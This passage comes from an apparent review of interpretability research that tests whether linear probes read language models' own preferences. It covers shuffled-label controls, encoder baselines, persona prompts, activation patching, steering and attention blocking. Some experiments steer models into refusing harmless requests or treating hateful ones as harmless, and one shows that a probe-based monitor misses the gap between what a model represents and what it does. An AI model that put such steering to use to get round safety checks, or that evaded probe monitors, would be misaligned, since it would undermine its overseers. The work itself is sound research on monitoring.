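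*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives a useful example of how to control for position. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate there but destroys any other pattern. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

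The same shuffle would work for preference, using topic instead of position. Suppose two maths problems have utilities of 2 and 1, and two harmful requests have utilities of −1 and −2. Shuffling utilities within each topic may swap those of the two maths problems, but both still rank above the harmful requests. If a probe reached a correlation of 0.85 with the real utilities and 0.70 with the shuffled ones, the difference would have to come from information that distinguishes tasks on the same topic.

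Researchers disagree about how much control tasks reveal. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label. The best solution to the control task is therefore to memorise the label of each known word and guess the most frequent label for the rest. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that probes a model through a prompt scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By this measure it would be the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone, since the activations may already contain what the control task requires.

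A more basic limitation is that a probe can have high selectivity for preference without detecting preference itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on models' internal workings, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target property. But a probe that only recognised maths would also do much better on the real labels than on random ones, because maths predicts Gemma's choices. Shuffling the labels within each topic would expose that probe, but not one that recognised finer details of content, such as a problem's difficulty.

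### Testing on topics absent from training

A probe that has learnt a separate score for each topic should fail on a topic it was not trained on. Gilg and colleagues had a language model sort their tasks into 14 topics. They trained a probe on 13 topics, applied it to the remaining one, and repeated this until every topic had been left out once. They then computed a single correlation over the pooled predictions.

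| Model | Familiar topics | Topics absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

The share of variation explained drops from 75% to 70% for Gemma's probe and from 89% to 76% for Qwen's. Qwen's probe is more accurate in both columns but seems to depend more on having seen the topic. Because the predictions are pooled, a good score also requires placing each new topic at about the right level relative to the others, which a list of topic averages can't do for a topic it doesn't include.

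However, the separation between topics is imperfect. A second language model that sorted the tasks agreed with the first on 88.2% of the 2,822 tasks for which both used the same set of labels. Roughly one task in eight could have gone under another topic, so some maths-like problems may have stayed in the training data when maths was left out. Topics also overlap in content, so a probe that has never seen a task labelled as harmful may still have learnt from legal and security questions that requests for help with fraud rank low.

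Probes for language proficiency show why this kind of test is worth running. Researchers trained probes on activations from Qwen's embedding models to grade texts by language learners, using nine collections in seven languages. The probes did well on the collections they were trained on, where they far outperformed a baseline that used only surface features of the text. On other collections, performance collapsed for every type of probe and every size of model. The probes had learnt the peculiarities of each collection, such as its topics, exercises and grading method, and the comparison with the surface baseline had not revealed this.

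The probe's predictions of preference hold up much better when the topic changes, so the probe must detect something more general than individual topics. That could still be a feature of the prompts' content, such as the need for invention that stories, jokes and persuasive essays share. A probe that detected this need could rank a new creative topic correctly.

### Comparing with a separate text model

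A text encoder turns a passage into a single vector, called an embedding. As a baseline, researchers embed each task's text and train a second probe to predict the same utilities from the embeddings. The encoder has no access to the activations of the model under study, so the second probe's accuracy shows how much of the preference can be predicted from the text alone.

The result depends heavily on the encoder. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has 22 million parameters. On topics absent from training, a probe on this encoder's embeddings reached a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the chat version of Gemma-3-27B. A commenter objected that the encoder was too small to be a fair baseline and suggested Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is over 360 times larger. When the post's author tried it, it did almost as well as activations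 from the pre-trained version of Gemma, which had reached 0.63. So roughly half of the original gap seems to have come from the encoder's weakness.

Gilg and colleagues used the larger encoder. The probes on Gemma and Qwen still predicted utilities better than it did, and their lead widened on topics absent from training. But the encoder separated harmful requests from harmless ones better than the probe did at the end of the user's turn, so the preference probe has no advantage for someone who only wants to flag harmful requests of this kind.

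A probe on the model's activations may clearly outperform one on a strong encoder's embeddings for two reasons. The activations may contain an evaluation that the text doesn't reveal, or they may just describe the text in more detail than the embeddings do. The encoder baseline can also be too strict. Gilg and colleagues trained the encoder's probe on the model's utilities, so it may pick up some evaluative information, such as that people generally disapprove of fraud. They therefore treat it as a strong baseline for content, but not a purely descriptive one.

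The commenter also proposed a test that would help separate these explanations, which uses each of two models' activations to predict both models' preferences. If the activations merely describe the task, the ones that describe it better should best predict both sets of preferences. If they contain the model's own assessment, each model's activations should have an advantage in predicting that model's preferences.

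The author replied that different models tend to have similar preferences, which would make the results hard to interpret. If the utilities of A and B had a correlation of 0.95, even a perfect reading of B's assessment would predict A's preferences with a correlation of 0.95, so reading A's own assessment could do only slightly better. The test needs two models that disagree about many tasks.

### Comparing with the model before chat training

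Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. If the assistant's preferences come mainly from post-training, the pre-trained model's activations should represent the content of a task but less of the assistant's assessment of it. The pre-trained model also has the same architecture as the chat model, so it is a closer comparison than a text encoder.

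In the forum post's experiment, a probe on the pre-trained model's activations predicted the chat model's preferences on new topics with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the chat model's own activations. The pre-trained model's probe also lost much more accuracy when the topic was new. It trailed the chat model's probe most on safety-related topics, maths and coding, which developers emphasise in post-training. One would expect this pattern if post-training had added evaluations.

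But the two probes read different tokens. The chat model's probe read a token at the start of the assistant's turn. The pre-trained model had never learnt to use such tokens, so its probe read the last token of the task's text instead. This difference in position could account for part of the gap.

The author also raised a more mundane explanation, that post-training may only teach the model to gather information at the turn boundary. A chat model would then have a better summary of the task there, and a probe would do better even if the summary contained no evaluation. Averaging over the whole prompt in both models would make the comparison fairer, but the author acknowledged that it wouldn't remove this problem. The commenter agreed that comparing the pre-trained and chat models probably can't distinguish a better description of the task from access to the model's own preferences.

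The 0.63 correlation is also hard to explain, and the post offers two possibilities. The pre-trained model may learn what the characters in its training text value, and the assistant may later reuse that mechanism. Or the model may learn complex descriptive features that happen to predict the assistant's preferences well. If the second is right, content alone accounts for about 40% of the variation in utility, even on new topics.

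### Changing the preference and keeping the task

Prompts such as "You love cheese; you find math tedious" set two preferences against each other. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a simpler test with one preference per prompt. It used eight subjects, including cheese, cats and rainy weather, with one added prompt in favour of each and one against. For every task, the author measured how much the prompt changed both the model's probability of choosing the task and the probe's score. On tasks about the subject in the prompt, the two changes had a correlation of about 0.95. Gilg and colleagues report the same figure and also found the effect in Qwen.

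That figure overstates how well the probe works, because half of the prompts are positive and half negative. If the average change were twice as large as the variation around it, a probe that correctly predicted only the direction of each change would reach a correlation of 0.89. When the subject appeared inside an unrelated kind of task, the correlation was 0.86, close to the 0.88 for prompts with two opposing preferences.

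The post also reports that the model's utilities, measured again under the new prompts, had a correlation of only 0.11 with the original utilities. But the original probe predicted the new utilities at 0.63 when it read activations from prompts that contained the new preference.

A probe could still pass by combining the word "adore" with the subject it applies to. To make this shortcut harder, Gilg and colleagues changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to express either an interest or an aversion, and kept the other nine the same. In comparisons of the two versions, the probe ranked the relevant task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. Guessing would rank it first in about one case out of 40. The researchers acknowledge that these tests keep the task fixed but not every descriptive feature of the context. A text model reading the whole prompt would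 also see the changed sentence.

The experiment with an evil persona includes that comparison. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests and had a language model write a harmless request on the same topic for each. They supplied a reply that fulfilled each request and read the probe at the end of the reply, once with Gemma's default assistant persona and once with a persona called Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and despises constructive work. They also gave these conversations to the text encoder. The table shows the average score for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones.

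| Source of the score | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Gemma's probe rated harmless requests higher than harmful ones under the default persona, and the evil persona reversed this order. The encoder's difference between the two kinds of request shrank by about two thirds under the evil persona but didn't change sign. A third persona, Aura, claims to have subjective experience but isn't malicious. It narrowed the probe's gap between harmless and harmful requests without reversing it, so persona prompts don't in general reverse the probe's ratings.

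The reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only after a reply. At the end of the user's turn, before either model had written anything, the gap between harmful and harmless requests narrowed in both models but never changed sign. The evidence is therefore much weaker than the table suggests for someone who wants to read an assessment before the reply.

In the test of true and false statements, a reversal did occur before the reply. When the prompt described Gemma as a compulsive liar, the gap between the average scores for true and false statements went from about +1.9 standard deviations to −1.84. But a reversal alone doesn't prove that a probe reads an assessment. The text encoder's scores for true and false statements also reversed when the instructions told the model to lie and the researchers took the reading after a reply. The encoder can apparently predict that an instruction to lie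 goes with a false statement.

Gilg and colleagues argue that the encoder's reversal shows it can respond to a persona, so its failure to reverse for harmful requests isn't just a sign of a poor baseline. This is reasonable, but an explicit instruction to lie may be easier for an encoder to apply than a description of a cruel character. The researchers claim only that the two probes differ in how far their scores move with the persona, not that their own probe is the only evaluative one.

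### How much content remains in the score

A probe's score can reflect both the model's assessment and the content of the prompt. Gilg and colleagues' comparisons between personas give some idea of how much each contributes. The evil persona's utilities correlate at −0.146 with the default assistant's, so a probe that kept predicting the assistant's preferences would do slightly worse than chance on the evil persona. The assistant's probe instead predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of +0.243, so it follows the change of persona, but not very closely.

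When the researchers trained probes on one of the other personas and applied them to another, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the active persona's preferences and 0.67 with those of the training persona. For example, the scores of a probe trained on a mathematician and applied to a slacker still look more like the mathematician's preferences. The simplest explanation is that the probe has partly learnt which content its training persona likes.

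Training the probe on several personas reduces the problem. With 2,000 training tasks in every case, the average correlation on new personas rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. A rule such as "maths is good" can fit much of the data from one persona. But when the personas include a mathematician who likes a proof and a slacker who avoids it, no fixed score for the proof fits both, so the probe has to rely more on information that changes with the persona.

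### Removing the probe's direction and training again

An accurate probe may be only one of many that would have worked. To find the others, Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma's end-of-turn token at layer 32, removed its direction from the activations and trained another on what was left. If w is the list of the probe's weights and x an activation vector, the removal is

x′ = x − (w · x / ‖w‖²) w

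Afterwards w · x′ is zero for every task, so the old probe can no longer tell tasks apart. The new probe has to use a different direction, which the researchers then remove in the same way.

As Gilg and colleagues removed one direction after another, the correlation barely fell on new tasks from familiar topics, but it collapsed after the first removal on topics absent from training. Many directions predict Gemma's preferences, but only the first one generalises to new topics. They conclude that the later directions encode confounds specific to particular topics. A test set drawn from the training topics would not have revealed this difference, and a researcher who found one of the later directions could have reported nearly the same accuracy.

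Tests with other personas complicate this conclusion. Across 20 persona prompts, the first direction predicted the persona's utilities with a median correlation of 0.58, and the second with 0.55. A direction that only identified topics couldn't track how preferences change between personas. The second direction may encode an assessment in a form that works only for topics in the probe's training data.

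The third direction behaves more like a probe that scores tasks by their content. Its average correlation was about 0.50 for personas with positive values, but only 0.16 for those whose prompts reversed the usual preferences. Such a probe would show the same pattern, because it would do well when the persona's preferences were similar to the assistant's.

The same direction can thus pass a test on held-out topics but fail one that changes the persona, or the reverse, so a probe should be tested on both. The table lists what passing each test rules out.

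| Test | What it rules out | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | The probe can fit any labels equally well | Topic, format or any other real pattern |
| Labels shuffled within topics | The probe reads only the topic | Finer content, such as difficulty |
| Topics absent from training | The probe learnt a separate score for each topic | Content that several topics share |
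| Strong text encoder | The embedding predicts the labels just as well | The model describes the text in more detail |
| Pre-trained model | Pre-training alone makes the labels equally readable | Post-training improved the summary at the turn boundary |
| Changed preference, same task | Each task has a fixed score | The wording of the added text |
| Changed preference, compared with an encoder | The encoder can infer the same change from the wording | The model understands the wording better than the encoder does |
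| Repeated removal, tested on new topics | All accurate directions generalise equally well | Content that several topics share |

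## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can read a model's assessment accurately from activations that have no effect on the reply. To check for an effect, researchers change the activations while the model is running and compare the output with that of an ordinary run. They have four main ways to do this.

| Method | What the researcher does | What a change in the output suggests |
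|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Replaces a vector with the one from another run | Later computation uses something in that vector |
| Steering | Adds a chosen direction to the activations | The model responds to that direction |
| Removal of a direction | Subtracts the part of each vector that lies along the direction | The model needed that part |
| Attention blocking | Stops one token from attending to another | Information passes along that route |

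Each method needs a control, because a large enough disturbance can change the output regardless of what the activations contained. If the output stays the same, the model may not use the information, or it may have another copy that the researcher did not change. *Representation Without Control* (2026) recommends combining a probe with steering, since a direction that a probe can read may have no causal effect on the output.

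### Patching the end-of-turn token

Gilg and colleagues patched the end-of-turn token in Gemma-3-27B to find out whether it stores the model's choice between two tasks. They took 100 tasks of widely varying utility and used all 4,950 pairs in both orders. Suppose a prompt lists a maths problem first and an essay second:

1. Run a prompt with the same tasks in reverse order, and record the vectors at the end-of-turn token.
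2. Run the original prompt, but replace its vectors at that token with the recorded ones.
3. Let the model reply, and check whether its choice has changed.

Replacing the vectors at all layers flipped 56.9% of the choices. The researchers also replaced the vector at one layer at a time.

| Layer | Choices flipped |
|---|---|
| Up to 24 | almost none |
| 25 to 27 | a rising share |
| 28 to 34 | more than half |
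| 35 and later | almost none |

The model seems to store the choice at this token after layer 24. If the researcher replaces the vector earlier, the following layers can still compute the original choice from the original prompt and store it there. By layer 35, the information has apparently already reached later tokens, so replacing the vector is too late to affect them. A probe at layer 40 may therefore be accurate even though it reads a leftover copy that the model no longer uses.

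The recorded vector could contain the chosen task's position, such as "the second one", or its identity. To distinguish the two, Gilg and colleagues took vectors from 200 orderings and inserted them into different prompts at all layers.

| Prompt that receives the vectors | Choices flipped |
|---|---|
| Same two tasks in reverse order | about 84% |
| Same, but with the labels 1 and 2 instead of A and B | about 75% |
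| Two unrelated tasks | about 31% |

The small effect of new labels suggests that the token stores more than the letter the model is about to write. With unrelated tasks, the chosen task is no longer available, so Gilg and colleagues attribute the 31% to position and the remaining 53 percentage points (84 − 31) to the identity of the task. They conclude that the token stores both position and identity.

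This derivation has a problem, because position and identity favour different tasks when the prompt is reversed. If the model picks the maths problem in both orders, its choice in the reversed prompt is the second task. The second task in the original prompt is the essay, so a stored position would flip the choice, while a stored identity would keep it on the maths problem. If the model always picks whichever task comes first, only a stored identity could cause a flip. The two parts can't both have contributed to the same flip, so it's unclear that the 84% divides this way.

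The drop to 31% could also have a simpler cause. With unrelated tasks, the model may already be choosing the position that the inserted vectors push it towards. If that happens half the time and those cases count as failures to flip, a purely positional signal that works 84% of the time would flip only 42% of choices. Separating pairs where the model picks the same task in both orders from pairs where it picks the same position would help test this explanation.

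Gilg and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it supports the narrower conclusion that the end-of-turn token holds information about the choice and that later computation uses it.

But the experiment concerns a choice between two tasks, and the researchers trained their probe on prompts with a single task, where there is no choice to store. The token could hold "pick the second one" in the first kind of prompt and an evaluation of the task in the second, with no connection between them. Patching also replaces all 5,376 numbers in a vector, most of which may have nothing to do with preference. A closer test of the probe would replace only the part along its direction *w*:

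x′ = x + ((w · d − w · x) / ‖w‖²) w

Here *x* is the original vector and *d* is the recorded one. The probe then gives *x′* the same score as *d*, and the part of *x* at right angles to *w* stays unchanged. If choices still flipped, the information the probe reads would be affecting them.

### Steering on the task's own tokens

Steering tests the probe's direction more directly. Gilg and colleagues again showed Gemma two tasks, but this time they added the direction to every token of one task and subtracted it from every token of the other:

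x′ = x ± c · m · w / ‖w‖

where *m* is the average length of the vectors at that layer and *c* sets the strength. At layer 23, the probability of choosing a given task rose from about 0.01 at *c* = −0.06 to about 0.99 at *c* = +0.06. A random direction of the same length had no effect. Steering worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other wasn't, so it could overcome a strong initial preference.

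The test used 150 pairs. Gilg and colleagues had chosen the layer using a separate sample of 50 pairs, two of which were also in the test. They chose the range of *c* after seeing the results, so the extreme values of 0.01 and 0.99 are exploratory. The choice of range alone is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

Steering a single task had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, lowering one could reliably make the model pick the other, but raising one had only a small effect. The researchers suggest that Gemma already values most ordinary tasks highly, which leaves little room to raise them further.

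With the evil persona, Gilg and colleagues could make the model choose a harmless task by steering that task up, even though the persona prompt asks for the opposite. This suggests that the direction doesn't just make the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

The effect of steering also depends on which tokens the researcher steers. In one experiment, Gilg and colleagues used long business prompts with an ethical problem, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. They replaced the problem with a routine detail and steered negatively on that passage. The model then raised an ethical concern in 49% of its replies. When they steered a neutral passage of similar length instead, it did so in 2%.

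Steering Gemma's choice between tasks works best at layers 17 to 26, and patching the end-of-turn token works at layers 28 to 34. This is consistent with Gemma evaluating each task on the task's own tokens, then storing its choice at the end-of-turn token, and then using that choice to begin the reply. A researcher could test this by steering at layer 23, recording the end-of-turn vector a few layers later, and inserting it into a run without steering. If the choice changed in the second run too, the effect of steering would have to pass at least partly through that token.

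Steering shows that Gemma responds to the probe's direction, but not that Gemma normally relies on it, because the researcher may add more of the direction to the activations than an ordinary prompt would.

### Removing the direction

If Gemma relied only on the probe's direction, removing it should disrupt the model's choices. Gilg and colleagues subtracted the part of every token's vector that lies along this direction, at one or more layers, and repeated the comparisons. The model made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs, even at layer 23, where steering has the most effect.

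Removing a random direction preserved only 75% to 96% of the choices, which is odd because a random direction should matter less than the probe's. One possible reason is that the researchers matched the lengths of the directions but not the size of the part they subtracted. In 5,376 dimensions, the part of a vector along a random direction is typically about 1.4% of the vector's length (1/√5,376). If the part along the probe's direction is smaller than that, removing it would disturb the model less.

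Gilg and colleagues' explanation is that many other directions contribute to the choice. Their repeated-removal experiment supports this, since later probes still predicted utility on familiar topics. So removing one direction leaves plenty of information about preference in the activations, and the model can presumably use it too.

Amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a more thorough version of this test. The researcher removes directions until no linear probe can recover the property, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes. As a control, the researcher removes the same number of random directions. Until someone does this for preference, the result shows only that no single direction is necessary, and the model might still need the information.

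### Accurate probes that barely steer

A probe's accuracy poorly predicts how well its direction steers the model. Gilg and colleagues compared steering Qwen-3.5-122B at layer 38 with steering Gemma at layer 23.

| Model | Probe's correlation with utility | Change in choice probability from steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.874 | 0.94 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.946 | 0.06 |

None of the six layers they tried in Qwen came close to Gemma's result. Increasing the strength at layer 38 to as much as twice the average vector length didn't help either, and the effect stayed between 0.05 and 0.17.

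Qwen's architecture may be part of the reason steering failed. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP networks, and steering along one direction tends to have less effect on large models of this kind. The researchers say that methods that account for this routing have worked on similar models. Their Qwen experiment used only ten pairs of tasks, which is enough to rule out an effect like Gemma's but not to measure a small one well. The result shows only that this way of changing Qwen's assessment doesn't work, so the model may still use the assessment.

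### A question that reverses the usual answer

Steering can also produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the last instruction token and another for refusal at the final prompt token. Adding either direction made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction and up to 100% with the refusal direction. We can't tell from these refusals whether the model now treats the requests as harmful.

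They therefore designed a "reply inversion task". After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The correct answer to a harmful request is then a word that normally begins a helpful reply, and the correct answer to a harmless one resembles a refusal.

| Intervention | Correct answer without steering | Effect of steering |
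|---|---|---|
| Add harmfulness to a harmless request | "No" | answers shift to "Certainly" |
| Add refusal to a harmless request | "No" | answers mostly stay at "No" |
| Subtract harmfulness from a harmful request | "Certainly" | answers shift to "No" |
| Subtract refusal from a harmful request | "Certainly" | answers mostly stay at "Certainly" |

The harmfulness direction makes the model refuse an ordinary request but answer "Certainly" here. It must therefore affect how the model judges the request, since only making words of refusal more likely would not produce "Certainly". The refusal direction favours "No" whatever the question, which is consistent with it only making words of refusal more likely.

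The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because Zhao and colleagues tested the two directions at different positions. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the template, because it had almost no effect on the request's tokens alone. That weak effect is consistent with refusal forming later in the prompt. The models were also small, and some versions of the question led them to answer the original request instead.

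Steering results also depend on the examples used to compute the harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues tried to make Qwen 2 treat hateful and violent requests as harmless. At the best layer, the model answered "No" in 100% of cases when they subtracted a direction computed from examples in the same category of harm, 52% when the direction was averaged over all categories, and 32% when it came from political campaigning. A steering experiment may therefore fail because the researcher used the wrong examples.

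### Information that the model doesn't act on

Sometimes the activations contain the right information but the reply doesn't reflect it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages from people sharing something they made. Some senders want recognition and others want criticism, but both kinds of message end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only an earlier sentence shows which the sender wants.

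At the final prompt token of Qwen2.5-3B, a linear probe identified whether the sender wanted recognition with 100% accuracy, even for phrasings absent from training. A classifier that only counted words scored 48%, about the same as guessing. But when the sender wanted recognition, the model gave it without unrequested feedback only 65% of the time. Steering the model along a direction closely related to the probe's raised this to 98%.

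| Model | Intent respected by default | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The probe was equally accurate in all six models, but only the first three showed a clear gap between what the probe could read and what the model did. A monitor that relied on the probe would predict the same behaviour from all six.

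The models seem to use the sender's intent to some extent, although Kwon describes it as discarded. They offered feedback in 63% to 80% of cases when the sender asked for it, compared with 35% in Qwen2.5-3B when the sender wanted recognition. A fairer description is that the intent has too little influence on the reply.

The steering result also has limits. In the two smaller Qwen models, the same vector reduced how often the model gave feedback that senders had explicitly requested, from 77% to 7% in one and from 80% to 12% in the other. For another pair of intents, wanting support or wanting help, a probe could read the intent, but the learned direction steered no better than random ones.

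In Qwen2.5-3B, as in Gemma, the most readable layer isn't the best one to steer. The probe reached 100% at layer 24, where steering had almost no effect, while steering at layer 28 raised respect for the intent to 100%. Kwon warns against concluding from this that the model loses the information between these layers, because many features become readable before steering works, including ones that the model acts on.

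In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B a question together with its own earlier answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. Steering at the line break after the answer changed the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the next token, a probe could still read the confidence, but steering and patching had no effect. A probe can thus work equally well at two adjacent tokens when only one of them affects the output.

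### Blocking attention to the original text

None of the methods so far shows that a summary is sufficient, because the model can still attend to the original text. Attention blocking can prevent this. If the researcher sets the attention score between one token's query and another's key to minus infinity, the second token's value gets no weight, and no information passes directly from the second token to the first in that layer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) blocks more than one layer at once, because the information could otherwise pass through another layer.

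Kumaran and colleagues used this method to trace how information about confidence reaches the colon at the end of the prompt, where the model begins its rating. In a short version of the prompt, they blocked attention in groups of 12 neighbouring layers.

| Blocked route | Ratings whose first token changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Colon to the question and answer | about 10%, same as the control | |
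| Colon to the line break after the answer | about 21% | 30 to 36 |
| Line break to the answer | about 20% | 22 to 28 |

The control blocked the colon from attending to the token after the line break. The results suggest that the line break collects information from the answer, and that the colon then gets this information from the line break rather than directly from the question and answer. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether a summary suffices. It concerns an answer the model has already given, but that answer was part of the prompt, so all of this computation happened during the prefill.

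The result doesn't fully show that the summary is enough. About four in five ratings kept the same first token even without the direct route from the colon to the line break, so there must be other routes or sources of information. In the original, longer prompt, blocking that route had no effect. More than a hundred tokens lay between the line break and the colon, and any of them could have passed the information on.

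*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes the same problem in models that process both images and text. Blocking the final token from reading the question lowered accuracy only from 58.8% to 53.2%, because the tokens in between could still read it. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a model had to find a shape in an image and answer with a letter. Blocking the final token from reading the image left 98.5% of its answers unchanged, but this result alone does not show where the model had stored the answer. Blocking every token from the shape's name onwards left only 32.6% unchanged.

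A stronger test for preference would use a two-task prompt and, at every layer, block all tokens after the end-of-turn token from attending to any token before it except the marker that opens the sequence. As *All for One* (2025) notes, tokens often attend strongly to the first token, so blocking it could disrupt the model for unrelated reasons. If the model still chose the same task, the end-of-turn token would be sufficient for the choice. *CASE* (2026) similarly proves that when a model can't attend to the instructions while it answers, they can influence the answer only through the written reasoning in between.

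The researcher should measure only the words that announce the choice, because the model would need the original text again to carry out the task. A second run should block the end-of-turn token but leave the text visible, to test whether the model can still make the choice without the summary. The same two runs would work for a single request, with refusal as the outcome. None of these studies reports this experiment for a model's assessment of a task before it replies. The result may differ between kinds of assessment, since *All for One* finds that models do mental arithmetic at the last token, using information transferred from earlier tokens.

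## Predicting success, difficulty and the form of the reply

When a probe predicts that a model will get a maths problem wrong, a researcher can check the prediction by letting the model answer and marking the result. The same method works for predictions about the length of a reply or the option the model will pick. This makes labels easy to obtain, but these outcomes are often predictable from the text of the prompt as well.

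### Labels from the model's own replies

Dong and colleagues collected their labels in three steps:

1. Give the model a prompt and record the vectors from which it will produce the first token of the reply.
2. Let the model write the reply, always taking the most probable next token.
3. Measure a property of the reply and use it as the label for the recorded vectors.

They did this for six properties. They call the fifth one "answer confidence", but its label is whether the answer was right.

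| Property | What the prompt asks for | Label | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | an ordinary answer | number of tokens | |
| Reasoning steps | a maths solution in numbered steps | number of steps | |
| Character | a story continuation with a new animal | one of four animals | 25% |
| Answer choice | a short explanation, then an option | one of five options | 20% |
| Correctness | an analysis, then an option | right or wrong | 50% |
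| Factual consistency | a discussion, then a stance on a statement | stance fits the facts or not | 50% |

The researchers wanted properties that the first token doesn't reveal, so they dropped stories that named the animal in the first two words and replies that opened with the chosen option. They tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the pre-trained versions of the same models. Predicted length and number of steps correlated strongly with the real values in the chat models and more weakly in the pre-trained ones. Probes for the other four properties beat chance in both kinds of model. They also beat chance on a second dataset for the same task, though with lower accuracy. Networks with 8 to 32 hidden units, depending on the property, were enough.

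Beating chance is a weak test, though, because a maths problem with many quantities usually needs many steps, and a probe on a text encoder might predict the number of steps quite well. Dong and colleagues didn't run that comparison, but they did compare the length probe with the models' own estimates, by prompting each model to state how many tokens its answer would take. The pre-trained models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most chat models' estimates were only slightly better. The probe therefore extracts information that is missing from the models' stated estimates, but that information could still be a feature of the question.

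The training and test data also included replies cut off shortly before the key information, with the vectors taken at the cut. The overall scores therefore seem to mix readings from before the reply with readings from inside it, and predicting the animal just after "a chatty" is easier than predicting it before the story begins. A separate analysis by position is more reassuring, since accuracy for both the animal and correctness was high at the start of the reply, though it fell in the middle and rose again towards the end.

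Within each of four model families, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, probes predicted the reply's structure and content better in larger models. The pattern didn't hold across families. Dong and colleagues interpret it as better planning in larger models, but larger models may also represent the prompt in more detail or write more predictable replies. The comparison excludes correctness because the larger models made too few mistakes for balanced labels.

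A probe may be unnecessary for properties that show in the first token. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) sorted about 3,000 chats into refusals, greetings, replies to thanks and ordinary answers, using only the probabilities that a model assigns to the first token of its reply. Each chat got the majority label of its three nearest neighbours. This label was correct for 99.4% to 99.8% of chats in five open models, and for 97.4% in GPT-4o and 97.9% in Gemini 2.0 Flash, which return only the 20 most probable tokens.

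These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the labels came from the prompts. Every harmful request counted as a refusal whether or not the model refused, and a simple text classifier could recognise "Thank you for your help!" The exceptions are better evidence. Some chats labelled as ordinary were missing part of their text, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence below, and these often lay closer to the refusals because the model had to explain that it couldn't help. A request for a cake recipe also moved towards the refusals when a system prompt forbade that recipe. The first-token probabilities are therefore a low-compute baseline for any refusal probe at the final prompt token.

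A program can also easily check whether a reply obeys an instruction, such as a ban on commas. In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (ICLR 2025), Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues found a direction that predicts whether the reply will comply. It carried over to new tasks but not to new kinds of instruction, and it was related more closely to the phrasing of the prompt than to the difficulty of the task or the instruction. Phrasing is part of the prompt's content, but a model may also obey some wordings more reliably than others. If so, a probe that responds to phrasing would still be predicting this model's behaviour.

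### Predicting a correct answer from the question

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested how well the correctness direction they had learnt from trivia works on other subjects, reading it at the last token of each question. They compared it with logistic regression on question embeddings from a separate OpenAI model, and with the confidence the model gave when prompted for it. The table gives the AUROC range across six models.

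| Test questions | Activations | Question embeddings | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

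On trivia, the embeddings beat the activations in five of the six models. The comparison slightly favours the embeddings, because their probe used logistic regression, which usually detects better than the difference of means used on the activations. On other subjects, the activations do better. The embedding probe seems to have learnt which trivia questions are hard, which is little help with cities or arithmetic, while the activations contain something that carries over. There are exceptions, such as Llama 3.3 70B, whose stated confidence predicted its success at arithmetic better than the activation probe did (0.91 compared with 0.84).

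The direction needs little data. About 160 trivia questions gave robust results, and 2,560 matched the full set of more than 48,000.

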